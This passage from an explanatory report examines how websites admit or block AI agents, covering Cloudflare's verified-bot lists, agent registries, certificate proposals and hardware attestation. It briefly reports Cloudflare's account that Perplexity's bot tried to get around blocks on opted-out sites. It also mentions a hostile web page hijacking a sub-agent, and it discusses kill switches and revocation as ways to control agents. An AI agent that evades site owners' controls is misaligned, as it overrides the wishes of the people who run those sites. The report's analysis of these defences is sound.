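This affects which mistakes get corrected. A browser maker that rejects a good CA annoys its own users, who can switch to another browser. If a protection company wrongly refuses the woman's agent, she loses her seat and the agent's operator may lose a customer, but the seller is the one paying the protection company. If somebody else buys the seat, the seller loses nothing and may never hear about the error, but it will certainly complain if the company lets in a scalper. List keepers therefore have more reason to fix wrongful admissions than wrongful refusals, at least until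 agents bring in enough sales for website owners to notice losing them.

### Applying to Cloudflare

Cloudflare has published its list of verified bots since 2022. In August 2025 it added a separate class, signed agents, for software that end users direct. Because customers decide what Cloudflare's own remote browser does, it didn't qualify as a verified bot, but a scanning tool that Cloudflare ran on the same browser did qualify.

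Cloudflare merged the two classes on 1 July 2026. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots* (2026), every admitted bot or agent is now "Verified", with a label showing who can operate it. The label is "Direct" if only the operator can send requests in its name, and "Intermediary" if many end users can, as with the woman's shopping agent. Cloudflare warns that a site may trust an intermediary without trusting everyone who uses it, and is experimenting with a header that would pass on information about the end user.

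Cloudflare requires an applicant to identify itself reliably, through Web Bot Auth, a published list of IP addresses or reverse DNS. The applicant must also keep to reasonable request rates and obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner specifies what bots may fetch. Cloudflare rejects applicants it has seen attacking sites or evading their owners' wishes.

The operator fills in a form declaring what the bot does, what it keeps from the pages it reads, and who directs it. Cloudflare's staff used to assess every application by hand, but the number of new bots submitted each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026). Software now checks whether the bot is already listed, whether its User-Agent pattern is specific enough, and whether its identification method works. Cloudflare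 can immediately list a bot that passes, and staff review the rest.

These automated checks mostly cover the first test. Good behaviour is harder to establish for a newcomer, because Cloudflare has seen little of its traffic. Cloudflare's earlier *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that the bot would show up in Cloudflare's samples. A program someone wrote to buy themselves an occasional concert ticket could never have qualified. The current criteria don't mention a minimum number of requests.

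Sources disagree on whether Cloudflare's dashboard tells operators why they were rejected. PPC Land reports that since August 2026 the dashboard has given the reason and the steps needed to fix the problem. The later version of Cloudflare's *Verified bots* documentation states that the dashboard doesn't show the reason and that operators should ask customer support. Neither source describes an appeal to anyone outside Cloudflare.

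Here is how the process compares with Mozilla's for CAs:

| | Mozilla's root program | Cloudflare's Verified bots |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | CAs | Operators of bots and agents |
| Main evidence | Yearly audits and public documents | Automated identity checks and observed behaviour |
| Public discussion | Six weeks | None described |
| Who decides | Mozilla | Cloudflare |
| Typical wait | Up to two years | Sometimes none, if the automated checks succeed |

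Cloudflare's process is much quicker and cheaper for the applicant, as it should be, since a bad agent can do less damage than a bad CA. But outsiders have less opportunity to question a decision. Cloudflare's *Control starts with Transparency* presents Certificate Transparency as a model and suggests that publishers would have more confidence if bots' identities were similarly public. Anyone can see which bots Cloudflare has accepted in its directory, but to check whether it treats applicants fairly, an outsider would also need to see the applications it has rejected. The new submission history shows operators only their own submissions.

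### What admission is worth

Cloudflare used to let bots with Verified status through by default, but this changed in July 2026. Lee and Becker explain that the treatment of Verified bots now depends on which types of bot the website allows, while Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default.

Cloudflare also announced that, from 15 September 2026, domains new to its service would by default block agents and AI-training crawlers on pages with advertising. It reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. Suppose the ticket seller joins Cloudflare in October, runs advertisements on its event pages and leaves the settings alone. The woman's agent would then be unable to read the concert page, even if it is Verified, correctly signed and honest. The seller can change the setting only if it knows the setting exists.

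Large operators had more success in shaping the rules. Some companies use a single crawler both to index pages for search and to collect text for AI training. The July plan would have blocked Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot from sites that had chosen to block training, unless the owner opted out of the change. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Cloudflare offered an alternative on the day the plan was due to take effect, which keeps these crawlers available for search. Google and Apple honour requests not to train on a site's pages, while Bing's support for such requests in robots.txt was still pending. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) calls the arrangement a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft, and introduces an "Accountable" designation for it.

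Website owners probably wanted this too, because most need to appear in Google's search results. But Google's position resembles that of the largest CAs, which browser makers can't remove without hurting their own users, and a small agent operator has no such protection.

### Removal

Cloudflare can remove a bot if its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose, if an attacker takes over its IP addresses, or if the operator leaves security holes unpatched. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth". The documentation doesn't mention a notice period before removal.

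Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots in 2025. According to Cloudflare, Perplexity's bot tried to reach pages on sites that had opted out of scraping, then tried to get around the controls that blocked it. Cloudflare published its evidence, as Google did against Entrust. But Google gave Entrust's customers months to move to another certificate authority, while someone who relies on a delisted agent can't transfer its place on the list to another agent.

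Cloudflare is working on a more graduated penalty than delisting. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduces a system that keeps checking whether admitted bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a website returns error 429, "Too Many Requests". Cloudflare plans to publish a "trust band" for each bot based on the results. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* that customers would later be able to set the level of trust below which their site treats a bot differently. Cloudflare hasn't set a date.

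Compliance with robots.txt and a modest number of requests are better signals for judging crawlers than shopping agents. A scalper's agent could meet both conditions and still buy seats for a broker who had already reached the purchase limit.

### Hosting companies and payment networks

Other companies are building their own ways to recognise agents. Casey Gowrie of Vercel, which hosts websites, described the company's approach at the July 2025 meeting. Gowrie wanted to tell customers a bot's identity, keep a record of whether it respects robots.txt, and let customers decide how to respond. Gowrie thought that agents running in data centres should probably be verified, but wasn't sure how to handle an AI that drives a browser.

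Payment networks have a more direct interest in shopping agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay are both built on Web Bot Auth. Visa's protocol is meant to let merchants recognise AI shopping agents, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Cloudflare Collaborates with Leading Payments Companies to Secure and Enable Agentic Commerce* (2025).

A payment network is well placed to keep an admission list because it already has rules for the banks and merchants that use it, and procedures for disputed purchases. If an operator's agents kept buying things that customers hadn't approved, the network would see the disputes, whereas a company that only filters web traffic might not. However, dispute records wouldn't help a website judge an agent that compares prices and leaves without buying anything. They also wouldn't enforce the ticket limit on their own, because a broker has no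 reason to dispute its own purchases.

An operator that Visa and Mastercard both refused would also have few other ways to pay. The card networks' schemes could therefore let a second small group of companies, in addition to the protection companies, decide which agents are admitted.

### Lists that anyone can publish

Cloudflare has proposed a common format that would let many parties keep lists. A registry, as Cloudflare calls such a list, is a plain text file of web addresses. A consumer group's registry of shopping agents might look like this:

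```
# Shopping agents we have tested
https://agent.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
https://helper.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
```

Anyone can write a registry and put it on a website or send it by email. The ticket seller could load several, perhaps one from Cloudflare and one from the consumer group, and accept an agent that appears on either. Cloudflare publishes its own registry in this format, so a site can use Cloudflare's choices without being a Cloudflare customer.

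The addresses in a registry can lead to a "card" for each agent. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) defines fields for the agent's name, contact details, purpose, expected request rate and keys. Every field is optional, and the operator fills them in, so a card is reliable only if the operator is. A scalper, for example, could describe its agent as a personal shopping assistant.

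Under the draft, a website normally learns of a removal when it next downloads the registry. To let websites know sooner, the registry's keeper can send a signed notice to those that have asked for such notices, which then download the registry again to confirm the change. Web Bot Auth alone has no such notices.

Guerreiro and colleagues also allow private registries that only authorised clients can read. A security company might want to hide its list from competitors or attackers. But a small operator couldn't look itself up in a private registry, and might not know why its agent kept failing.

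A common format makes it easy to publish a list, but not to judge agents. Cloudflare can observe how an agent behaves on a fifth of the web's domains, while the consumer group can only run tests and collect complaints. Most websites will probably copy a few well-maintained lists, as software developers do with root stores.

### The gatekeeper dispute

An essay called "The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers" sharply criticised the August 2025 launch of signed agents. Ingram quotes it at length in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* and identifies its pseudonymous author as Jordi Montes, a programmer. Montes accepts that malicious agents exist and that websites need to identify agents, but he objects to a list run by one company, which he compares to a border checkpoint: "We need protocols, not gatekeepers." He would prefer each request to carry proof of who authorised it, in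 a form anyone could check.

Ingram points out that Montes has built a payment service for agents and so has an interest in their spread, but Ingram still shares the concern. Cloudflare cut off the harassment forum Kiwi Farms even though its chief executive, Matthew Prince, called it "dangerous" for a company in Cloudflare's position to do that to a website. People who agreed with that decision may object to later ones.

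In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) calls request signatures the right foundation but criticizes Cloudflare's list of agents. Cloudflare sets the policy for the list, checks the agents and sells the resulting signal to its customers. Nemethi considers this rational for the company but bad for new agents, and asks for a neutral directory.

TWiT's *Cloudflare's Internet Gatekeeping*, an AI-generated summary of a podcast discussion, warns of Cloudflare becoming "the universal certificate authority for web agents". Cloudflare's role is closer to that of Chrome's root program, which decides whose valid signatures to accept. Cloudflare doesn't have to certify that a key belongs to agent.example, because an ordinary CA already vouches for the domain.

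Cloudflare replies that websites make the final choice. Lee and Becker write that "customer choice is paramount", and any site owner can change the defaults to admit an unlisted agent. The registry format is also supposed to let other lists compete with Cloudflare's. Both points are true, but most of Cloudflare's influence comes from owners who never open the settings, and a competing list has no effect on them. Montes's alternative, in which an agent carries proof that its user authorised a purchase, wouldn't remove the need for lists either, because the seller would still have to decide whether to trust an operator it had never heard of.

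### What the IETF left out

*Web Bot Auth Background and Context*, Nottingham's slides for the July 2025 IETF meeting, listed two possible "choke points". One was authorisation, the decision about which bots to let in, which he noted was already a choke point on the web. The other was the root of identity, which would be a new one.

The working group's approved charter, published in IESG's *WG Action* (2025), states that new authentication methods can burden bots and websites. It calls for care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks", but doesn't use the phrase "choke points". It also requires an operational document, due in August 2026, that addresses the effects on the openness of the web.

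The group has largely avoided creating a new root of identity, because Web Bot Auth uses domain names and existing CAs. Its charter excludes "tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots", so the group can't set rules for admission lists. It can explain how the lists might affect openness, but the companies that keep them still control the choke point that Nottingham said already existed.

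Twelve days after the charter was approved, many participants at the group's meeting in Montréal disagreed with it. The chairs dropped the planned technical sessions to discuss what problem the group was trying to solve, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025).

Daniel Gillmor described a bot that a consumer magazine might use to check the prices a website shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the website can block it or show it a better price. Samuel Schlesinger found the example very compelling. Signing is voluntary, so the magazine could leave its bot's requests unsigned, but that works only on websites that still serve unidentified bots. Gillmor's objection is much stronger if websites block those bots by default.

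Gillmor also predicted that websites and hostile bots would keep trying to outwit each other even with Web Bot Auth, so its main effect would be to give well-funded operators preferential access. Alissa Cooper agreed that commercial companies would be fine and wanted the group to focus on independent operators with few resources. Thibault Meunier, who co-wrote the protocol, answered that he too wanted bots to have fair access. The protocol costs a hobbyist almost nothing, so any preferential access would come from the lists. The "Accountable" arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft suggests that Gillmor's concern was reasonable.

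Cooper also objected that a bot's identity is a poor proxy for its behaviour. Cloudflare's trust bands would partly address this by measuring conduct after admission. But a record of conduct must still be tied to an identity, and Nottingham acknowledged that as reputations accumulate, they favour established bots and encourage centralisation.

Eric Rescorla questioned the group's aim. He wanted it to protect websites from heavy traffic without singling out particular bots, because he feared that doing so would threaten anonymous browsing. His approach would suit a website whose servers are overloaded, but limiting traffic wouldn't be enough for the ticket seller, which also has to stop a broker who makes very few requests.

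### Thirty years of email reputation

John Levine told the Montréal meeting that the discussion felt very similar to the spam problem. A mail server, like a website, receives traffic from strangers and has to decide what to accept. Senders can sign their messages with a key published under their domain name, which is almost the same idea as Web Bot Auth. Receivers combine the result of the signature check with shared blocklists and their own records of how each sender has behaved.

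Email signatures gave honest senders a stable name under which they could build a good reputation, but they didn't stop spam by themselves, because spammers can register domains and sign their messages too. Receivers can choose among several blocklists, and Cloudflare hopes for roughly the same choice among agent registries. But a handful of large mailbox providers handle so much mail that their private judgements matter most, and someone who runs a small mail server can struggle to get messages delivered.

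Levine observed that email reputation is still imperfect after three decades, and advised the group to study its bad ideas as well as its good ones. Mistakes are also easier to recover from in email, because a receiver can put a doubtful message in the spam folder, where the recipient may still find it. Websites have no equivalent for agents they refuse, and the concert may have sold out by the time the woman discovers the problem.

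### What the courts have settled

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity raised the question of whether a website can use the law to keep an agent out. In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer sees the dispute as a choice between platforms' own rules and open protocols that let agents prove who they are and who authorised them.

The appeals court that lifted Amazon's injunction has not ordered Amazon to serve Perplexity's agent. Even if Amazon lost the legal argument completely, it could still try to block the agent by technical means.

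The ruling may therefore make admission lists more important. If websites can't rely on a court to stop an unwanted agent, they have more reason to pay a protection company to do it. Even if a court upholds an operator's right to act for its users, the protection company could still block its agent.

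## Proposals to issue certificates to agents

Several engineers want certificate authorities to vouch for agents as they do for websites. A site such as a ticket seller would choose a few authorities to trust, and an unfamiliar agent operator could get a certificate from one of them instead of applying to every site's admission list.

*AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (Hood, 2026) argues most directly from the example of website certificates. It extends the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), Hood's own proposal for how agents should send requests. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) keeps X.509, the certificate format that websites use, and adds a trust level and a list of permitted actions. The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to a domain name. Its main developer, GoDaddy, sells domain names and runs a certificate authority.

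Hood's and Sharif's proposals are individual IETF drafts, which have no official standing. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless the author updates it. The IETF warns readers, in a notice on every draft, not to cite it except as "work in progress". Sharif's draft is labelled "Standards Track", but this is only the status Sharif hopes it will reach. ANS also has an individual draft, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), which was due to expire on 15 October 2026. On 10 November the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took on ANS, with a technical steering committee and the support of eleven organisations. The published specifications are still drafts, according to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*.

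### What the issuers would check

| | AGTP certificate | X.509 agent profile | ANS identity certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A CA, or the platform that registered the agent | Any CA | A private CA, at the request of a registration authority |
| What the issuer checks | The agent's origin document, and that the permissions don't exceed those in it | Control of the domain, and that the request came from a platform acting for the owner | Control of the domain |
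| Main contents | Agent's ID, owner, permissions, trust tier | Owner, trust level, permissions, delegation limit, kill switch | Domain name and version number |
| Recommended lifetime | Up to 90 days | 1 hour to 365 days | Set by the private CA |
| How it ends early | Revocation, with a broadcast that closes open connections | Revocation or the kill switch | Revocation, with an entry in a public log |
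| Who would supervise the issuer | Whoever decides which roots AGTP software trusts | Each relying party | Whoever decides which issuers comply with ANS |

In Hood's system, every agent starts with an "Agent Genesis", a permanent signed document that records its owner and permissions. The agent's ID is

Agent-ID = H(Agent Genesis without its signature),

so the ID stays the same when the operator renews the certificate with a new key. Hood invites DigiCert, Let's Encrypt and other existing CAs to issue these certificates, and argues that they would need only some new fields and new checks.

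In Hood's detailed steps, however, a "governance platform" fills in the certificate, compares its permissions with those in the Agent Genesis and signs it with the platform's own CA key. The platform also issues the Agent Genesis, so it is comparing two of its own documents and, unlike a CA that checks a domain, has no outside evidence. Hood does want stronger evidence, such as a DNS record, for the top tier of agents.

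Sharif defines five trust levels, each of which includes the permissions of those below it:

| Level | Name | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Unknown | Reading and monitoring |
| L1 | Registered | Searching and summarising |
| L2 | Verified | Creating records and sending messages |
| L3 | Trusted | Paying and purchasing |
| L4 | Critical | Deleting data and making large payments, with a person's approval each time |

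A relying party accepts an action only if

the agent's level is high enough **and** the certificate lists a permission that covers the action.

The woman's agent would therefore need L3 and a permission such as "purchase". Sharif's own example certificate, for a fictional Samsung procurement agent, includes permission to purchase but only L2, so a seller that followed the rules would refuse the agent's orders. The example is easy to correct, but a CA wouldn't have to catch the same mismatch in a real request. Sharif requires the CA to check that permissions are spelled correctly, not that the agent should have them.

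### The ticket agent gets a certificate

ANS is the furthest along, because GoDaddy already offers it as a service. According to GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents*, its public CA signs an agent's server certificate, and a separate private CA signs its identity certificate. Suppose the operator at agent.example wants to register version 1.0.0 of its shopping agent. GoDaddy's documentation describes these steps for enrolment:

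1. The operator sends the registration authority the agent's domain name, version number and web address, with a signing request for each certificate.
2. The registration authority checks control of agent.example with the ACME protocol, as a CA does for a website.
3. The operator receives both certificates. The identity certificate contains the name ans://v1.0.0.agent.example.
4. The operator adds records to its DNS that let others find and check the agent. GoDaddy does this automatically for domains it manages.
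5. The registration authority records the registration in a public log, and the agent becomes active.

The woman then asks for her concert ticket. *Agent Name Service*, the project's design document, describes how two registered agents can identify each other with mutual TLS. If the ticket seller supported the same method, the purchase would continue like this:

6. The agent connects to tickets.example. The seller's server shows its ordinary certificate and asks for one in return.
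7. The agent presents its identity certificate and proves that it holds the private key.
8. The seller checks the certificate against the private CA's root, which it must have installed beforehand.
9. If it wants more assurance, the seller follows a DNS record to the agent's entry in the log and checks that the certificate's fingerprint matches.
10. The seller decides whether to accept the order.

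The certificate doesn't help much with step 10. The seller knows that the caller registered as version 1.0.0 of the agent at agent.example, but Web Bot Auth would already have given the seller the domain name. Proof that the woman authorised the purchase would have to come separately, in a token that the registration authority neither issues nor checks.

With Web Bot Auth, someone who buys a lapsed domain can take over the old owner's reputation. The log in ANS adds some protection against this. The registration authority must revoke the old registration if it detects that control of the domain has changed. It checks control again whenever the operator renews the certificate or registers a new version, and a monitoring program watches for changes in the domain's registration details. Until the change is detected, the new owner still benefits from the old owner's record.

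### Trust levels are judgements

The analogy with websites works well for step 2. Two honest CAs that check control of agent.example at the same time should get the same answer. If a CA certifies the wrong applicant, a browser maker can say exactly what it did wrong.

Two honest CAs could easily disagree about whether a shopping agent deserves L2 or L3. Sharif says that the extra verification for L2 may include sanctions screening, checks on the owner or checks against an organisation's policies, so two L2 certificates can be based on different evidence. For L3, the agent's owner must have explicitly authorised it to handle money. A ticket broker would authorise its own agent to spend money, so the agent's L3 certificate would be accurate, but the seller still wouldn't know how many tickets the broker had already bought.

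Operators would also have a reason to look for a lenient CA. A CA that granted L3 too freely could defend each decision as a matter of opinion, which would make it harder to build a case like Google's against Entrust.

An earlier draft, *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026), goes further by putting a trust score from 0 to 100 in the certificate, which it likens to a credit score. Each organisation would run its own intermediate CA to certify its own agents, so a broker could give all its agents 100, whereas borrowers don't normally calculate their own credit scores. The later profile warns relying parties not to believe another organisation's trust levels unless they have specifically decided to. This is sensible, but it means the ticket seller has to investigate issuers before it can use their trust levels.

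ANS handles this better by keeping judgements out of the certificate. The registration authority confirms that the operator controls the domain and records what the operator declares. Separate companies can then publish competing scores for an agent's integrity, identity, solvency, behaviour and safety. The seller would still have to choose whose scores to believe, much as it now chooses an admission list. The design also gives higher identity scores to operators that buy certificates with company details, and a hobbyist may be unable to get such a certificate.

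### The same certificate after a new prompt

A certificate that labels an agent "trusted" can become misleading without being changed. The agent's operator could replace its model or rewrite its instructions while keeping the same private key, and the certificate would still verify. Websites can also change overnight, but this doesn't make a domain-validated certificate misleading because it doesn't certify the site's content.

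Sharif's earlier draft includes fields for the model's family and version, and an optional hash of the agent's code. The operator's own CA would sign these claims. Another optional field could hold evidence for the claims, possibly from hardware.

ANS requires a new version number and a new identity certificate for every change to the software. *Agent Name Service* advises operators to register again after changing the code, the model's weights, the prompts, the safety settings or the tools an agent may use. GoDaddy's software lets them do this with a single command. But *Agent Name Service* states that the version is a label the operator supplies, not a cryptographic link to the running code, and that the protocol can't enforce the advice. The monitoring program can detect when the agent's DNS records or published description no longer match the log, but it can't detect a new prompt.

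An honest operator that rents the model from another company might also miss a change. The version history would still be useful after a dispute, because it would show what the operator had claimed at the time.

### Shorter lives and faster revocation

The simplest answer proponents give to these problems is to make certificates expire sooner. Sharif's earlier draft recommends one hour by default, to limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. Each continuously running agent would then need at least 8,760 certificates a year, compared with about eight for a website with 47-day certificates. Software can handle that volume, but if an issuer went offline for two hours, every agent that relied on it would be left with an expired certificate.

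The draft also lets an agent's trust score fall while its certificate is valid. An agent with a score of 65 that loses 5 points an hour would fall to a seller's minimum of 60 after one hour, unless somebody reported good behaviour. But the issuer would still have to judge which reports to believe.

Sharif's later profile is less strict about expiry. It allows certificates to last a few hours for an agent with one task but up to 365 days for one that runs permanently, compared with the current 200-day limit for website certificates. To compensate, it recommends an OCSP query on every interaction, which would let the CA see where the woman's agent shops.

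The profile's kill switch stops an agent at the platform that runs it. An authorised person sends a signed request to an address in the certificate, and the platform must halt the agent at once and never restart it under the same certificate. If that address stops responding, the platform must treat the agent as revoked. This rule is cautious, but an attacker could stop an honest agent by taking the address offline. The switch is useful if an honest operator loses control of its agent, but a scalper who runs their own platform can ignore it.

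Hood wants the issuer to broadcast a revocation to every system connected to the agent, and wants those connections to close within about 30 seconds. At ten requests a second, a rogue agent could still send 300 requests in that time. The issuer would also need a way to reach the ticket seller's systems, which is easier to arrange inside one company than across the web.

### Limits on what an agent can pass on

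Delegation limits are a stronger answer, because software can check them. Suppose the woman's agent starts a second agent to compare seats. Under Sharif's rules, the second agent's certificate must satisfy

child's level ≤ parent's level

child's permissions ⊆ parent's permissions

child's delegation limit < parent's delegation limit.

If the first agent has L3, a delegation limit of 1, and permission to search and purchase, it could request a certificate that gives the second agent L1, a limit of 0, and permission only to search. If a hostile web page then took control of the second agent, that agent couldn't create a third or buy anything from a seller that checked its certificate. These rules don't require anyone to judge how trustworthy the second agent is, but they depend on the first agent's permissions being right.

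### What a log would reveal

All the proposals borrow the idea of public logs from Certificate Transparency. Hood's log isn't operating yet, and relying parties mustn't base decisions on its timestamps until a later version of the draft explains how to verify them. Sharif recommends using Certificate Transparency logs, but a new agent CA would first have to persuade the logs' operators to accept its root.

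ANS requires logging. The owner of agent.example could search the log for registrations it hadn't requested, just as a website owner can look for false certificates. A log can't expose a wrong trust level in the same way, because an outsider who sees L3 in an entry can't tell that it should have been L2.

The same company may run both the registration authority and the log, and GoDaddy publishes the log for its service under its own domain. *Agent Name Service* acknowledges that an intruder who took over a company running both could forge entries, and no one independent would check them. It proposes publishing the log's root hash on an outside ledger or having a different company run the log.

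### Who could remove a bad issuer?

Google could act against Entrust through Chrome, but websites that check agents don't share any such software. If the ticket seller stopped accepting a careless issuer's certificates, thousands of other sites could keep accepting them, and the issuer might not lose enough business to improve. Protection companies such as Cloudflare come closest to a browser maker's power, but relying on them to police issuers would return control to the gatekeepers.

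Hood recommends that issuers keep audit records, resolve disputes and carry insurance, and compares these measures to the audits that website CAs undergo. But browser makers reject CAs that don't submit to those audits, whereas issuers that ignore Hood's recommendations would face no such penalty. Hood may hold patent rights over the permission and revocation mechanisms, but offers to license them free of charge.

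Browser makers' supervision of existing CAs doesn't automatically extend to certificates for agents. The CA/Browser Forum's rules prohibit names like ans://v1.0.0.agent.example in publicly trusted server certificates, which is why ANS needs a private CA. Google also requires roots in Chrome to serve only websites, so a CA would need a separate root for certificates that agents use as clients. In GoDaddy's service, the Forum's rules cover the server certificate an agent presents when others connect to it, but not the identity certificate it presents when it connects to others, for example to shop.

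Courtney and colleagues plan for several registration authorities and a Federation Registry that distributes the roots of every authority that complies. Whoever decides which authorities comply would be running a root program, but the registry's decisions would have less effect than Google's unless most relying parties used its list automatically.

### The domain industry's interest

In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) argues that the internet "already has the blueprint" for trusting agents. Sine is chief strategy and legal officer at GoDaddy, which would gain if every operator needed a domain name and certificates. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* raises the same concern about other domain companies trying to shape agent identity.

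Not all the proposals call for a central registration authority. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes competing plans from Verisign, Identity Digital and Elliot Noss, the former head of the domain company Tucows. In Noss's plan, the agent signs its request with a key whose public half is in the DNS, and an identity service confirms who operates the agent. The service has to disclose how it checked, which would let a site such as a ticket seller's distinguish a careful check from a superficial one. In July 2026, the IETF held a special session on finding agents through the DNS, but no working group had formed by September.

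### Starting inside companies

Agent certificates make more sense inside a company. If the ticket seller issued them to its own agents, it could define what L3 allowed, configure all its systems to enforce those limits and switch off an agent that misbehaved. It would be both the issuer and the relying party, so it wouldn't need an outside body to remove a bad issuer.

Sharif cites a March 2026 survey by HID Global, an identity-technology company, in which 16% of enterprises were already issuing certificates to AI agents. *Agent Name Service* also allows private installations, either within one company or shared among partners. A group of concert venues could share one with the ticket seller after agreeing on an issuer and what their agents may buy. But the woman's agent would still arrive at the public website with a certificate from an issuer the seller might not know.

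## What hardware attestation can say about an agent

The ticket seller may not know who issued an agent's certificate, but it has probably heard of the company that made the agent's chip. Some engineers therefore want to tie an agent's identity to hardware. Their proposals tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | What can support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
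| The agent's key lives in a genuine chip | A manufacturer's endorsement and a fresh signature from the chip | What software is using the key, and for whom |
| This exact software and model are running | A measurement signed by the chip | How the software will respond to text it hasn't received yet |
| The agent will behave well | Tests and past conduct | Whether the next task resembles the earlier ones |

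A measurement directly supports only claims about which software an agent is running. It can also provide indirect evidence about behaviour. If somebody has tested one version of a shopping agent, a seller can use a matching hash to confirm that the test results apply to the agent it is dealing with. But the hash would also match if a scalper ran the same version.

### One identity per chip

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a permanent identity for each agent, tied to a physical security chip. Like the agent-certificate proposals, it is an individual IETF draft, and it was due to expire on 24 November 2026. Drake's company, 1id.com, already issues these identities, but the draft reports only just over twenty test enrolments.

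Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds a unique key certified by its manufacturer. To enrol an agent on such a computer:

1. The agent sends a registrar the chip's certificate and a new public key for signing.
2. The registrar follows the certificate to the manufacturer's root. It then computes H(chip's public key) as a fingerprint and checks that nobody has enrolled the chip before.
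3. The registrar encrypts a secret that the chip will decrypt only if the new signing key is in the same chip.
4. The agent returns the secret, and the registrar issues the identity.

After that, the agent uses the chip to obtain short-lived tokens, which it shows to websites. Drake recommends that these tokens last five minutes or less. The website also has to check that the agent holds the matching key, so a stolen token is useless by itself.

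A chip can back only one identity in each namespace (a set of identities that share one database). The binding is permanent so that nobody can escape a bad reputation by enrolling again. However, someone who buys a used laptop could then find that its chip already backs someone else's identity.

Agents without a TPM can still take part, at other tiers:

| Tier | Where the key is | Drake's rating against mass fake identities |
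|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A TPM | Highest |
| Portable | A USB security key or smartcard | High |
| Enclave | A protected part of a processor, such as Apple's Secure Enclave or Intel SGX | Medium |
| Virtual | A TPM simulated by a hypervisor | Medium, but no protection against whoever runs the hypervisor |
| Declared | Ordinary software | Lowest |

Drake models the organisation on domain name registration. A governance authority would set policy, registry operators would keep the databases, and competing registrars would enrol agents, much as GoDaddy sells domain names. The authority would also choose which chip makers' root certificates to accept, and Drake suggests that it follow Mozilla's or Chrome's root program. Chip makers would be the trust anchors, and the authority would supervise them.

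Nobody has set up this authority, and the shared namespace can't open without it. In the meantime, any domain owner can act as registrar for its own namespace. This undermines the rule of one identity per chip, because the same chip can enrol in every namespace. A broker could enrol one chip with seventy-five registrars and get seventy-five identities. The broker could also register a domain, act as its own registrar and enrol chips that don't exist.

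Drake acknowledges that a dishonest registrar could issue several identities for one chip. The authority is supposed to catch this through audits and by comparing fingerprints across namespaces, but websites don't normally see the fingerprints. Until the authority exists, the ticket seller would have to decide which registrars to trust. The comparison with domain names is also limited, because a domain registry can check its own database to see whether a name is taken, while a registry of chips also depends on each registrar having honestly examined the hardware.

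### The price of a fake identity

With an honest registry, creating *N* identities would require *N* devices, which Drake argues makes large-scale identity fraud "economically infeasible". The draft gives no prices. Whether the argument holds depends on what a fake identity can earn. It is worth buying if

cost of the device < profit per use × number of uses before a ban.

Drake's argument works well for a spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per message. If a USB security key costs $50 and the registry's users block the spammer after 1,000 messages, the spammer earns $1 from each key, for a net loss of $49.

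Requiring a hardware key for each account works badly for concert tickets. The broker in Giacomazzo's report made $833,000 from one Beyoncé concert with 1,300 accounts, or about $641 per account. Buying 1,300 keys would have cost $65,000, about 8% of that sum, even if the broker never used them again. If the $833,000 was profit, each key would have had to cost more than about $641 to make the scheme unprofitable at a single concert.

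Some criminals wouldn't need to buy devices, because malware can get signatures from the chips in other people's computers. Drake treats this attack as outside the draft's scope. Researchers have also extracted a signing key from Intel SGX, which is included in the enclave tier.

Hosted agents would do worse than the broker. A cloud server may run virtual machines for dozens of customers, but its TPM could back only one identity in each namespace. Most hosted agents would therefore probably get a virtual or declared identity, which would rank below the identities a scalper could get with a box of USB keys. A large operator could enrol one physical chip and use that identity for all its customers, but the seller would then learn roughly what it learns from a Web Bot Auth signature.

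Open-source agents could do better under hardware attestation than under admission lists. Someone who runs Browser Use on a laptop with a TPM could reach the highest tier without having a company or applying to Cloudflare. The drawback is that every website would see the same permanent identifier, which reduces privacy. Drake chose this deliberately, arguing that the reasons for letting people use pseudonyms don't apply to machines. But if an agent runs on one person's laptop and works only for her, a record of its activity also reveals hers. The draft lets an agent prove its tier without revealing its identity, but then a ticket seller can't count how many tickets the agent has bought.

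A hobbyist whose computer has no security chip would be in the declared tier. Drake suggests that registrars start with a limit of 20 such enrolments per hour from each IP address, which still allows 480 a day. A seller worried about brokers would have to be suspicious of everyone in the tier, including the hobbyist.

### Measuring a hosted agent

Drake's registry identifies the hardware and leaves the software to other systems. Suppose the operator at agent.example also wants to prove which agent it is running. It could use a protected virtual machine, as the ticket seller did for its payment program:

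1. As it starts, the virtual machine measures the container (the packaged agent program), the model's weights and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The register then holds a value *r*.
2. The seller sends a random number *n*, and the chip returns Sign(chip's private key, *r* ∥ *n* ∥ H(agent's public key)).
3. The seller checks the signature and compares *r* with the value for a version it accepts. If the model runs on a GPU, the seller also needs the GPU's report.
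4. The seller accepts web requests signed with the agent's key.

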